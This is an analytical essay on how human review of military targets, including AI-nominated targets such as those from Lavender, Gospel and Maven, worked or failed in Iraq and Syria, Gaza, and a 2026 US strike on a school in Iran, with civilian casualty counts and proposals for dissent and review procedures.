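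Lee and colleagues also note that in a small group, people can tell who holds an unusual opinion. If a targeting cell has one imagery analyst, her colleagues will know that an anonymous complaint about an image came from her. She could instead take her objection to someone outside the chain of command, who would confirm that she had seen the evidence and pass on the substance. Or everyone could write down a view of each doubtful target before the senior officer gives his. Nobody would then have to step forward to disagree, because everyone would be required to give a view.

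For urgent strikes, the flag has to be much simpler, like the spoken report of a possible child that would have held the launch in Kabul. Anonymity is not worth having here because the commander will need to ask the person what they saw.

### One officer and a screen

None of this helps an officer who approves nominations alone. Software can give her arguments to test her judgment against, but the form they take matters. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that analysed the options and one that played devil's advocate. The recommender was not always the most effective, and the analyser could be the better choice when the AI performed poorly. That fits target approval, where the officer often doesn't know how good the software is. A screen could show the evidence that a nominated warehouse is a depot beside the evidence that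 people live there, and leave the conclusion to her.

Showing people more detail on the screen does not always improve their judgement. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays changed how often people followed an AI's advice, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, and people rejected about 39 percent of its wrong advice and 28 percent of its right advice.

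Adding more approvers who see the same screen may not help either. Chiang and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that groups relied on wrong AI advice more than individuals did, perhaps because members followed one another. A single approver would gain more from an on-call intelligence officer who has the original reports and can pause a nomination.

Such a hold takes staff time and causes delay. If colleagues flagged 5 percent of 300 nominations a day and each written answer took 20 minutes, the headquarters would spend five hours a day writing them. The commander could delegate most of the answers, but not to the analyst who wrote the folder.

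## The record in Iraq and Syria, 2014 to 2019

Checking second sources, reviewing targets carefully and answering objections in writing take time, and commanders in battle rarely feel they have any to spare. The American-led air campaign against Islamic State, from August 2014 to March 2019, put one set of approval procedures under that pressure. People found nearly all the targets, but the bottleneck was similar to the one with software, because requests to strike arrived faster than senior officers could examine them.

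### Who approved a strike at the start

Until late 2015, nearly all American strikes that might put civilians at risk needed formal approval from the four-star general in charge of US Central Command in Florida, according to Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016). The level of approval required depended on how many civilians the staff thought were at risk.

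Staff built a case for each planned target and took it to a board. U.S. Central Command's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report* (2022), a declassified casualty file, describes one such target, a suspected Islamic State headquarters. Staff assessed that the group had held the buildings for almost a year and presented the target for approval at a commanding general's board in January 2017.

A large share of strikes were dynamic and went through strike cells instead. These were operations rooms on secure bases behind the front, where staff combined intelligence with requests from allied troops and directed aircraft. *The Air War Against the Islamic State*, a RAND study (Tarini, Haberman and Zeman, 2021), describes the main cells in Iraq, at Baghdad and Erbil, as having about 50 staff. Special operations forces ran smaller cells for Syria, with about 20 people working around the clock. Early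 in the campaign, some of these strikes needed the signature of a one-star or even a three-star general. Even then, a lieutenant colonel could clear defensive strikes, such as those to help troops under fire.

### Approval moves down the chain

Lieutenant General Charles Brown, who took charge of the air campaign in 2015, wanted colonels to be able to approve strikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gradualism to a Fault* (2021). *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, from the same magazine, reported that by April 2016 the commander of the anti-Islamic State task force or his deputy could accept risks to civilians that Central Command previously had to judge. Some decisions went to officers below them.

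Colonel Steve Warren, a Defense Department spokesman in Baghdad, told Military Times that this had happened gradually over about six months. When headquarters kept seeing the same type of target, such as oil trucks, it would eventually tell the task force, "You don't need to show us that anymore." Ending review after repeated approvals is sensible if someone has checked the results of the earlier strikes. But at the time the Pentagon acknowledged only 26 civilian deaths from more than 40,000 bombs, a figure outside experts thought far too low, so headquarters may have had little idea which types of strike were killing civilians.

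A larger change came in December 2016, two months into the battle for Mosul. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who then led the task force, issued Tactical Directive 1. Tarini and colleagues report that the directive let commanders of advisory teams approve strikes that previously needed a general's approval, provided that their own staff could direct the aircraft. A coalition spokesman confirmed to the Associated Press that some troops no longer had to go through a strike cell.

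The Pentagon nevertheless maintained that its rules of engagement had not changed (Business Insider, *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed*). The rules on what troops could attack may have stayed the same, but different people were now applying them. That matters under the Defense Department's own law of war manual, which favours sending riskier strikes to senior commanders because they are likely to understand the wider situation better and can draw on more resources for precautions (quoted in The Cipher Brief).

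Most strikes in Mosul still went through the cells after the directive. Tarini and colleagues explain that the cells could usually approve a strike faster than a commander on the ground. A force that adds specialists to a central team may therefore approve strikes faster without giving up the additional review.

### The case for speed

The military had serious reasons for delegating. A militant leader driving on an open road might be exposed for only a few minutes, and allied soldiers under fire could die while a request went to Florida. Major General Joseph Martin, who commanded the coalition's land forces in Iraq, credited Tactical Directive 1 with a "tremendous" improvement in responsiveness that let Iraqi forces move faster. An American air controller told Tarini and colleagues that, without the change, the coalition's Syrian partners could not have got the firepower they needed quickly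 enough to take Raqqa.

Iraqi troops advanced faster after the directive and took relatively few casualties in the first days of the push into western Mosul, according to RallyPoint's *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq*. That is some evidence for the military's argument, though the first days of an assault are a poor guide to the rest of it. Advocates of air power argue that the early caution also did harm. The Mitchell Institute's *Airpower Against the Islamic State* (2021) calls the original rules "excessively stringent" and cites them as one reason the campaign started badly.

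Commanders also argued that officers near the fighting knew more than a distant headquarters. It is plausible that those officers knew better where friendly troops were or which building shots were coming from, but much less plausible that they knew better who was sheltering in the basement.

### Mosul and Raqqa

A declassified file published by Airwars (2022) shows how little evidence a quick identification could rest on. Iraqi troops in Mosul reported fire from two buildings. A surveillance aircraft then spotted two armed men moving "tactically" about 55 metres away, and the strike cell judged them valid targets because of their weapons, their movements and the nearby shooting. After the launch, a third man walked into the target area and died with them. Reviewers later concluded with "reasonable certainty" that he too was a member of the enemy force, and they may have been right, but nobody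 had identified him before the launch.

On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a building in the Jadida district of Mosul to kill two snipers. At least 101 civilians died in its lower floors and four more in a building nearby. The coalition's investigators blamed the blast on Islamic State. According to TIME, Townsend said that commanders had decided within minutes, in a "battlefield emergency", and had relied on observations from the field because they had no time for an independent check for civilians. Commanders denied that the December rules had caused the deaths, according to The Washington Times (2017). Afterwards, coalition forces began watching for civilians whom Islamic State was holding in buildings.

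The battle for Raqqa, from June to October 2017, was more intense. The coalition fired more than 20,000 munitions into the city in five months, according to official figures in The Daily Beast's *They're Still Pulling Bodies Out of ISIS' Capital*. It carried out nearly 4,500 airstrikes in and around the city between May and October. In August it fired more than one bomb, missile, rocket or shell every eight minutes. An Air Force spokesperson confirmed that authority to approve strikes had moved from generals at headquarters to commanders "close to the fight".

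The Pentagon later commissioned RAND to study the battle. RAND interviewed more than 80 people and found that the vast majority of airstrikes were dynamic, which often left only minutes to assess the target and look for civilians. RAND's summary, which Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently reposted as *Civilian Casualties*, describes planners as "starved of local information". They had few sources inside the city and relied on aerial cameras that could not see into basements. Their Syrian partners, who were losing fighters, often preferred to have a whole building destroyed rather than search it for one sniper.

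A longer review would have helped only if someone had used the time to learn who was inside. CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians* reports RAND's finding that the coalition had limited its use of ground troops to keep those troops safe, so it lacked reliable information to tell fighters from civilians. The coalition had also given its Syrian partners only one hour of training in the law of war.

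### Official and independent counts

The table lists official and independent counts of civilian deaths, which do not always cover the same area or the same causes. The figure of 9,000 for Mosul, from an Associated Press investigation, includes people killed by every side.

| Place and period | Official count of deaths from coalition fire | Independent count |
|---|---|---|
| Raqqa, June to October 2017 | 21 by early 2018, 159 by April 2019, 178 by 2022 | 744 identified deaths, about 1,600 estimated |
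| Mosul, October 2016 to July 2017 | At least 321 by early 2018 | More than 9,000, from all sides |
| Iraq and Syria, 2017 | About 793, published in 2019 | About 1,600 in Raqqa alone |
| Iraq and Syria, August 2014 to May 2018 | At least 892 | 3,600 to 5,600 in Syria alone |

The estimate of 1,600 deaths in Raqqa comes from Amnesty International and Airwars, which had gathered 1,000 names and verified 641 deaths on the ground, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). The official figure for 2017 appears in a 2019 opinion article in The Intercept, and the totals up to May 2018 appear in PBS's *U.S.-led coalition strikes bombed trapped civilians in Syria, Amnesty says*.

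The official count for Raqqa grew more than eightfold in four years, so early official figures are weak evidence that a procedure was working. Townsend wrote in 2017 that less than 1 percent of strikes led to a credible report of civilian casualties (The Intercept, *Coalition Airstrikes in Raqqa Killed at Least 1,600 Civilians*, 2019). But that percentage depends on which reports the coalition accepted as credible. It had accepted 43 percent of the reports it had assessed from Mosul by mid-2017, and 11 percent of those from Raqqa by early 2018.

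RAND found that officials demanded something close to a "smoking gun" before investigating a report of civilian deaths, although their own standard required only that a death be more likely than not. After bombing a former school near Raqqa, they looked at surveillance images of the rubble, saw no clear sign of civilians and dismissed the reports. Human Rights Watch staff visited the site and collected the names of 40 people who had been killed.

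In December 2021 The New York Times published an investigation based on more than 1,300 Pentagon civilian casualty reports from the air war and on its reporters' visits to strike sites. At the sites they visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents but accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. In the worst case, in July 2016, American special operations forces bombed what they took for Islamic State staging areas near the Syrian village of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. They had hit houses where families were sheltering, and more than 120 villagers died. The strike took place five months before Tactical Directive 1, so the older procedure could also fail badly.

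### Talon Anvil and the self-defence route

The same newspaper reported that month on Talon Anvil, a secret special operations strike cell that carried out a significant part of the air war in Syria. *NYT*, The Week's summary of the report, describes three shifts of operators who sorted through drone video and tips from Kurdish and Syrian allies. The highest-ranking enlisted soldier on duty, often a sergeant first class, could order a strike.

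According to the newspaper's sources, the cell avoided slower review by describing nearly every strike as self-defence, even when the target was miles from any fighting. In November 2021, the newspaper had reported an Air Force officer's estimate that about 80 percent of the task force's strikes were classed as self-defence by late 2018. The Pentagon does not appear to have published its own figure. RAND's study of Raqqa independently supports part of this account. RAND found that the coalition carried out self-defence strikes for its Syrian partners quickly and with limited intelligence, but did not establish that anyone misused the label.

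Wes Bryant, a former strike controller, disputed the newspaper's account in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He wrote that enlisted soldiers never had final authority and that a senior officer always approved a strike or delegated the decision to a subordinate commander. He also defended the use of self-defence rules far from the front, adding that the ordinary route to a strike could take hours, days or weeks. Under American rules, troops may respond to "hostile intent", meaning an imminent threat, as well as to an actual attack, and may defend designated partners. Gun trucks driving towards an allied position can therefore count as an imminent threat while they are still miles away.

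He is right that distance alone does not make a strike improper. But he also counted as self-defence an attack on an enemy commander who was coordinating future attacks. On that reading, a force at war could describe a large share of its targets as threats to somebody. It then matters how imminent the threat was and who checked, but public records do not show either. Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union told senators that the newspaper's reporting was the best available evidence of abuse. She said military and intelligence officials had raised concerns at the time but had not got a meaningful investigation (Shamsi (2022), in *Answers to Questions for the Record of The Senate Judiciary Committee*).

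### How exceptions overtook the rule

Most strikes could escape the slow procedure without commanders having to repeal it. Headquarters had always excused defensive strikes, and it later excused familiar types of target and then strikes by qualified advisory teams. The offensives then made the conditions for these exceptions much easier to meet. An exception for troops under fire covers few strikes while the front is quiet, but many more during an assault on a city, when some allied unit is under fire for most of the day.

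An invented example shows how hard this can be to notice. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a week and 10 percent qualify for the fast route, so staff fully review 90. An offensive then raises the total to 500 strikes a week and 80 percent qualify, so staff fully review 100. The written rule is the same and the reviewers are busier, but the share of strikes that get a full review has fallen from 90 percent to 20 percent.

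A force can guard against this by tracking the share of strikes that use each exception. If the share passes a limit set in advance, the next commander up would have to renew the exception in writing or withdraw it. Someone outside the strike cell could also check a random sample of self-defence strikes the next day, when nobody's life depends on a quick answer. By 2019, special operations units with authority to approve strikes were holding monthly reviews of their errors, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Civilian Casualty Policy* (2019). Those reviews could also check whether each self-defence strike was in fact defensive.

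### What the record cannot separate

Reported civilian deaths rose steeply in early 2017, soon after Tactical Directive 1, but much else changed in the same months. The fighting moved into western Mosul and then Raqqa, and Islamic State was using civilians as shields. At the end of February, Defense Secretary James Mattis gave President Trump a plan to surround the group's cities and let no foreign fighters escape. Reported civilian deaths across Iraq and Syria rose sixfold in March, according to Airwars. RAND also listed the decision to encircle Raqqa as a cause of harm, because the encirclement made it harder for civilians to leave.

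Airwars' *Death in the City* (2018) identifies the intensity of the assault and the density of the population as the main drivers of civilian harm. Airwars (2018) also told a British parliamentary inquiry that allegations of civilian casualties in Mosul closely tracked the number of munitions fired. These findings suggest that delegation was not the main cause, but it may still have contributed, because faster approval was supposed to allow more strikes. If one civilian died for every ten strikes under either procedure, and delegation raised the number of strikes from 1,000 to 1,500, deaths would rise from 100 to 150. More strikes might also have shortened the battle and saved some lives later. The record is not sufficient to establish either effect.

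The Pentagon's own review, finished in April 2018, concluded that delegation "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties" (quoted by Bryant). The Soufan Center summarises the review as finding that delegation was not a major factor. The quoted wording does not rule out that delegation increased casualties indirectly, through the number of strikes. The review also had poor data. It relied on confirmed deaths from 2015 to 2017, and shortly before it finished, the coalition had confirmed only 21 deaths in Raqqa.

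According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations*, two members of the review team also warned that a study based on interviews would miss many misidentifications, because troops are generally unaware of them when they happen. They expected the military to undercount such mistakes systematically, because few Americans were on the ground and outside reports had to pass strict tests.

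A better test would compare strikes in the same district and week according to who approved them and under which rule. Urgent strikes would still differ from planned ones, but comparing strikes on similar targets that were approved in different ways could show whether the extra review prevented deaths. The military kept logs that might allow part of this comparison. But RAND found casualty records scattered across separate servers, and one official had to fly to another country to retrieve a database for a single investigation.

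## The record in Gaza since 2023

Much of the record from Iraq and Syria comes from files that the American military released or had to hand over after losing in court. Israel does not appear to have published comparable files from Gaza, so the evidence on how it approved targets comes mainly from anonymous soldiers and the military's replies to them. The war began after a Hamas-led attack killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Gaza's Health Ministry has since counted more than 73,000 dead, according to PBS.

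The two most important systems here are the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which nominates buildings and other structures, and Lavender, which gives nearly everyone in Gaza a militancy score from 1 to 100.

### Who has described the approvals

For *Lavender*, an investigation published by +972 in April 2024, Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with software that generated targets. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* (2023) relied on seven current and former members of the intelligence services, some of whom spoke mainly about earlier wars. According to Country News, The New York Times's investigation of December 2024 drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped select or vet targets.

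These sources are less independent than their number suggests. UPI (2024) wrote that the Guardian had confirmed the Lavender report, but Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian. Both outlets quoted the same six officers, so their reports count as one source.

Human Rights Watch (2024) worked from public statements, press reports, interviews with experts and journalists, and data that the Israeli military had posted online, apparently by mistake. It could not document when or where the military had used the tools.

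### Twenty seconds for each name

The 20-second figure comes from B., a senior officer who used Lavender. He told Abraham that he spent about that long on each suspected junior militant, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only that the target was male, which he could tell from a voice. Other officers also described this single check, but Abraham attributes the timing only to B.

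A strike received more human attention than the 20 seconds B. described, because a separate examination of expected civilian harm followed. The figure also does not apply to senior commanders, whose cases another officer thought worth the time to verify. B.'s account is unflattering to himself, so he is less likely to have invented it, but one officer's account cannot establish what was typical.

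Lack of time is also a doubtful explanation, given his numbers. Reviewing sixty nominations at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. At five minutes each, it would take five hours, which still fits into a shift, though B. may have had other work. He said officers had checked more at first and stopped because the software was usually right.

The army's own sample put Lavender's error rate at 10 percent, but that figure depends on what counted as an error. Abraham writes that the sample tested people's affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere he describes the wrong 10 percent as people outside its military wing. A civil defence worker could be affiliated with the Hamas government without being a fighter, and someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included such workers. If the people checking the sample also counted such people as correctly marked, more than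 10 percent of those marked may have been unlawful targets.

Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. According to a legal analysis published by the Lieber Institute, the software may have misidentified thousands of civilians. This inference is reasonable if the error rate held across the list, but the army did not bomb everyone on it. B. called 37,000 a peak and said the total changed with the cut-off score. On days when targets ran short, officers attacked people with lower scores.

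According to B., most mistakes came from phones that a militant had given to a son, an older brother or a stranger, nearly all of whom would pass a check that the target was male.

The military may be able to measure Lavender's error rate better than anyone outside it. In 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* described a classified list of 47,653 people whom Israeli intelligence considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The army confirmed that the database existed. Intelligence sources said the names came from the groups' own captured documents, which the journalists could not verify. If Lavender did not also use those documents, comparing its list with the database would test it against independent evidence. The 83 percent in the title is not Lavender's error rate, because civilians also die beside correctly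 identified militants.

### From two human sources to one

In earlier wars an officer had to cross-check evidence that a person was a senior militant, find his home and establish when he was there. Several people who had worked on those wars told the Guardian that staff discussed each case and a legal adviser signed it off (article copied in the AI Incident Database).

Two people familiar with the work told The Washington Post, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, that the army had also required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm Lavender's predictions, but cut this to one at the start of the war. Officers who spoke to Abraham said that nobody had to examine the raw intelligence once the army had approved automatic use of the lists. The two accounts may describe different units or different weeks.

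Either change could matter a great deal. In the invented example of 1,000 nominations, two independent checks left four wrong targets, one left 20 and none left 100. But nobody has reported whether Israel's two pieces of intelligence had to come from independent sources.

### Pressure for more targets

No investigation has reported a workload cap, and several officers described pressure to increase the number of targets. B. said his superiors shouted at staff to bring them more. A source in the army's target-production centre, which had hundreds of officers and soldiers, told +972 Magazine, "We are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate."

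Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, according to its military. In the 11-day operation of May 2021, it attacked about 136 a day. Public figures do not show how many nominations officers rejected or how many people reviewed them, so outsiders cannot calculate each reviewer's workload.

One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system in a day, on his own initiative, because the pace of attacks had dropped. Spending even 20 seconds on each name would have taken him six hours and 40 minutes. A cap on additions, or a rule requiring someone more senior to approve a batch of that size, might have stopped him. Human Rights Watch's argument that a force cannot plead time pressure of its own making applies here, because the force was short of targets and commanders could have accepted fewer strikes.

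### Objections without a procedure

Less is known about dissent than about any other safeguard in Gaza. Some of the officers who spoke to Abraham had misgivings, including about the training data and the value of killing low-ranking men. But none described a formal way to object to a nomination, or any strike that was stopped because someone objected. The military's devil's advocate office reviews broad assessments and offers no obvious route for such objections.

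The Jerusalem Post, summarising The Washington Post's investigation, reports that senior officers debated the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny. The debate concerned the system as a whole, and it is unclear whether it changed any procedure. B. took some of his concerns to a journalist months after the strikes.

### When the last check became optional

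The strictest earlier check applied to high-rise buildings. A source who had worked on such targets told +972 Magazine that evacuation took two to three hours. Staff phoned residents, fired warning missiles and used drone footage to confirm that people were leaving. Staff could therefore prepare target files on the assumption that nobody would die.

The magazine found at least two cases after 7 October in which Israel destroyed entire residential high-rises without warning. It assumed that these buildings belonged to the same category of target. If so, omitting the warning also invalidated the estimate in the file, unless someone recalculated it.

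The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, acknowledged that crews no longer used "roof knocking", a small warning strike on the roof, "where there is an enemy". The military also said that it had made more than 25,000 live phone calls to warn people during the war, and that it gave individual warnings when circumstances allowed.

To target suspected militants at home, the army used a tracking program called Where's Daddy?, which alerted an officer when a person's phone reached his house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military had a tool with this function but confirmed no other technical details. Hours could pass between the alert and the strike. One officer recalled a target who was home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force struck at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Even if someone enters or leaves a house only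 once every 12 hours on average, there is a 44 percent chance that someone will have done so within seven hours.

Three officers told Abraham that they had witnessed a strike on a family home whose intended target was not there. An Amnesty International investigation gives this some outside support. It found that a Hamas member lived in an apartment building where a strike on 10 October killed 40 people, but that he was out at the time. One officer said that staff sometimes confirmed a target's location again and sometimes relied on his having been home in the last few hours, which suggests that checks had become discretionary.

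Abraham's sources said the army also stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior suspects. In earlier wars, staff had listened to relatives' phone calls to learn who had died. Without that step, an officer who bombed the wrong family might never find out, and the army lost a way to measure its error rate.

### Estimating who was at home

In 2023, five intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that target files stated how many civilians an attack on a home was likely to kill. One said, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." Officers whom Abraham interviewed later explained how staff got the number, and their account suggests that certainty was misplaced.

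The software first estimated how many people had lived in a house before the war, based on the building's size and a list of residents. It then reduced that number by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had supposedly left. If half had left, a house of ten people was counted as having five. In earlier operations, staff had watched houses to check such estimates, but they stopped doing so to save time.

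This method can estimate a district's population correctly while getting the number of people in every house wrong. Suppose 100 houses held ten people each and half the residents have left. The software assigns five people to each house, which gives the correct total of 500. But if the remaining residents have gathered in 25 houses, each of those holds 20 people and the other 75 are empty. Under a limit of five civilian deaths, an officer could approve a strike on any of the 100 houses, including the 25 that hold 20 people each. One of Abraham's sources described bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there together.

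The evacuation figures came largely from mobile phone data. Officers showed journalists a map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks, coloured by the share of residents who had left each one. Gaza had 2.3 million residents before the war, an average of about 3,700 per block. Human Rights Watch warned that cell tower data give only a rough location, and that power cuts and network damage made them less reliable. The files it found online held population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, but it could not confirm how the military had used them.

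Estimates may have been better for some strikes. Two people told The Washington Post that software also analysed drone footage to count civilians in an area, according to The Jerusalem Post. Nukta's summary of the New York Times investigation uses the phrase "crude statistical model". Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha, who ran the phone system, said it was not perfect but gave commanders the information they needed.

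### What changed, and when

Before the war, the army usually reserved strikes on family homes for senior commanders. A security official told +972 Magazine that he could not always get approval to hit a house even when the predicted civilian death toll in the file was five or fewer.

Ynetnews, citing the New York Times investigation, reports that senior command issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October giving mid-ranking officers wide authority over thousands of targets. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that these officers could approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. According to Dawn, the military also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. That limit would have forced commanders to choose between targets, however quickly officers approved them.

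About two weeks later, the army began using Lavender's lists automatically. B. recalled that the number of civilian deaths permitted for a junior suspect was 15 in the first week, fell to five, and then rose again. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. These strikes are consistent with a higher limit, but a death toll cannot show how many deaths the approving officer expected.

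By April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure, Abraham's sources said. One of them, E., said these strikes lasted only a week or two and ended mainly to save bombs. His timeline is hard to reconcile with automatic approval beginning two weeks into the war, or with another officer's recollection that the tracking list grew to tens of thousands some weeks later. Ending these strikes did not by itself restore the checks on other kinds, and no published account appears to describe the return of the two-source rule, the surveillance of houses or the assessments after strikes on junior suspects.

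### The military's answers

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave its fullest answer to the Guardian in April 2024. It described Lavender as a database, called information systems "merely tools for analysts", and cited the rule that analysts examine targets independently. It said commanders must also use several methods and sources to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike. The IDF said that it reviews targets before striking, that it considers civilians when choosing munitions, and that most of its munitions were precision-guided. It also accused Hamas of using civilians as shields.

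Under the military's stated procedure, software helps only in the early gathering of intelligence. Later stages include corroboration, oversight and review by legal advisers. An intelligence official told The Washington Post that the tools do not make decisions autonomously.

| Reported claim | The military's answer |
|---|---|
| An AI system predicts who is a militant | Denied |
| Officers adopted Lavender's output without independent examination | Denied, by citing its directives |
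| Officers applied a fixed civilian limit to junior suspects | Denied; it says it assesses each strike individually |
| Reviewers spent 20 seconds and checked only that the target was male | Not addressed specifically |
| An internal sample found 10 percent of targets wrong | Not addressed |
| Bombs fell hours after the last sign of the target | Not addressed specifically; it says it reviews targets before strikes |
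| Staff stopped assessing strikes on junior suspects | Not addressed |
| The rules of engagement changed after 7 October | Acknowledged; it says its methods remained lawful |

The statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) opens by calling some of the claims baseless, without identifying them. Much of it describes what the directives require, but officers could have ignored those directives even if the description is accurate.

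The first denial is the hardest to accept as written. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". It learned from data on known militants and ranked other people by how closely they resembled those militants. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The military may mean that a score does not count as an identification until an analyst confirms it, but that reading depends on a confirmation step that its officers said they had skipped.

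Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the Israeli military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. According to Ynetnews, the military told The Washington Post that the tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage". Better intelligence could reduce collateral damage in a given strike, but the military has not published figures to support its claim.

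### Software, orders or anger

The timing suggests that orders, more than the software, drove up the death toll. Senior command loosened the rules within hours of the attack, about two weeks before the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists automatically. Israel had already used AI to find targets in 2021, under stricter rules and at a much slower pace. Some of the deadliest strikes also had little to do with whom the software nominated. Truthout summarises a later +972 investigation into strikes that levelled whole blocks because the army could not locate a Hamas commander precisely. One strike killed at least 126 people, 68 of them children.

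But carrying out the order required names, and B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war. Intelligence sources said that the air force had run out of valuable targets after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. Those shortages had unintentionally limited the earlier campaigns. In 2023 the Gospel refilled the list, which let the bombing continue without interruption, two people told The Washington Post, according to NZ Herald. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* casts doubt on whether the Gospel was as sophisticated or autonomous as reports suggested. If it was not, analysts did more of the work and the software contributed less to refilling the list.

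All six officers Abraham interviewed said that the massacres and kidnappings of 7 October greatly influenced strike policy, and one saw "an element of revenge". Anger could explain the order and the apparent lack of objections to it. It explains less well why the limit on civilian deaths went down and then up again, or why the army saved its expensive guided bombs for senior targets.

Because all three came within two weeks of each other, in a much larger war than the earlier ones, interviews cannot separate their effects. The people involved may not have experienced them separately either. B., who had lost people on 7 October, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he told Abraham. "And that made it easier."

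## The 2026 Iran campaign and the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of what outsiders know about how the school became a target comes from anonymous officials describing an investigation. The Pentagon appears not to have published that investigation as of a month after the November elections, so some of the details the officials gave may turn out to be wrong.

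### More than 1,000 targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The Pentagon said in a sworn declaration that they struck 2,000 within 96 hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by 11 March US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets and Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. The American total averages about 460 targets a day, slightly more than the 430 a day that Israel reported for its first weeks in Gaza.

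Many of the targets in Iran were probably fixed installations that planners had known about for years. These should be easier to review, because a force can examine a naval base long before a war. But the records all age at the same time, and a decision to attack at short notice leaves little time to update thousands of them.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation published that September. Staff received the order for an extensive assault in the last days of February and had much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. They relied on Maven to prepare target lists quickly. Five people familiar with the operations told reporters that both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the administration, and its headline goes further than the investigation,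 in which reliance on AI was one of several causes.

### The death toll

Most of the death counts come from Iranian officials. State media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died (Human Rights Watch, 2026), while Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva told Reuters (2026) that 150 students had died. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths.

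Later American reporting gives lower figures for children. The Los Angeles Times estimated 120, according to The Decoder, and Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among more than 150 dead. Bloomberg's figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the Iranian one. Human Rights Watch examined lists with dozens of names and matched some of the names to body bags and caskets, which confirms individual deaths but not a total. Four months after the strike, AP (2026) wrote that there was still no final accounting. Even the lower totals are well above the 105 civilians known to have died in the Jadida strike in Mosul.

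### A school in a military record

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The compound next door was still in military use and was the intended target, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Human Rights Watch, citing the preliminary inquiry, reported that Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

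Satellite images had shown for years that the school was separate from the base. By 2016 there was a fence between them and the school had its own entrance, according to a Common Dreams summary of a CNN report. Bloomberg says the walls and entrances were completed in 2017. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

These dates weaken the most common explanation, which is that the imagery was old. The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the target was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. An image from that year should have shown the pitch and the painted walls. Either the image was older than reported, or it was too poor to show them, or nobody examined it for signs of civilian use. A newer image would have solved the first two problems, but the third requires someone assigned to check whether the building is still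 military.

The age of the data would have been a serious risk even if this site had not changed. If buildings on such sites change use only once in 50 years on average, seven-year-old data would be out of date for about 13 percent of them, or 130 in a list of 1,000. Many of those would have gone from one military use to another, but a reviewer can't tell which without checking.

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to the Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability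 Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

The analyst's note had no natural recipient because nobody was about to attack the building. Someone might have felt obliged to reply if the analyst had objected to a planned strike. A dissent channel that opens only when a strike is imminent would have missed the note, because seven years later the analyst may have moved to another job. The note needed to stay attached to the building. The database could, for instance, put any target with an unresolved note about civilian use on hold until an officer has answered it.

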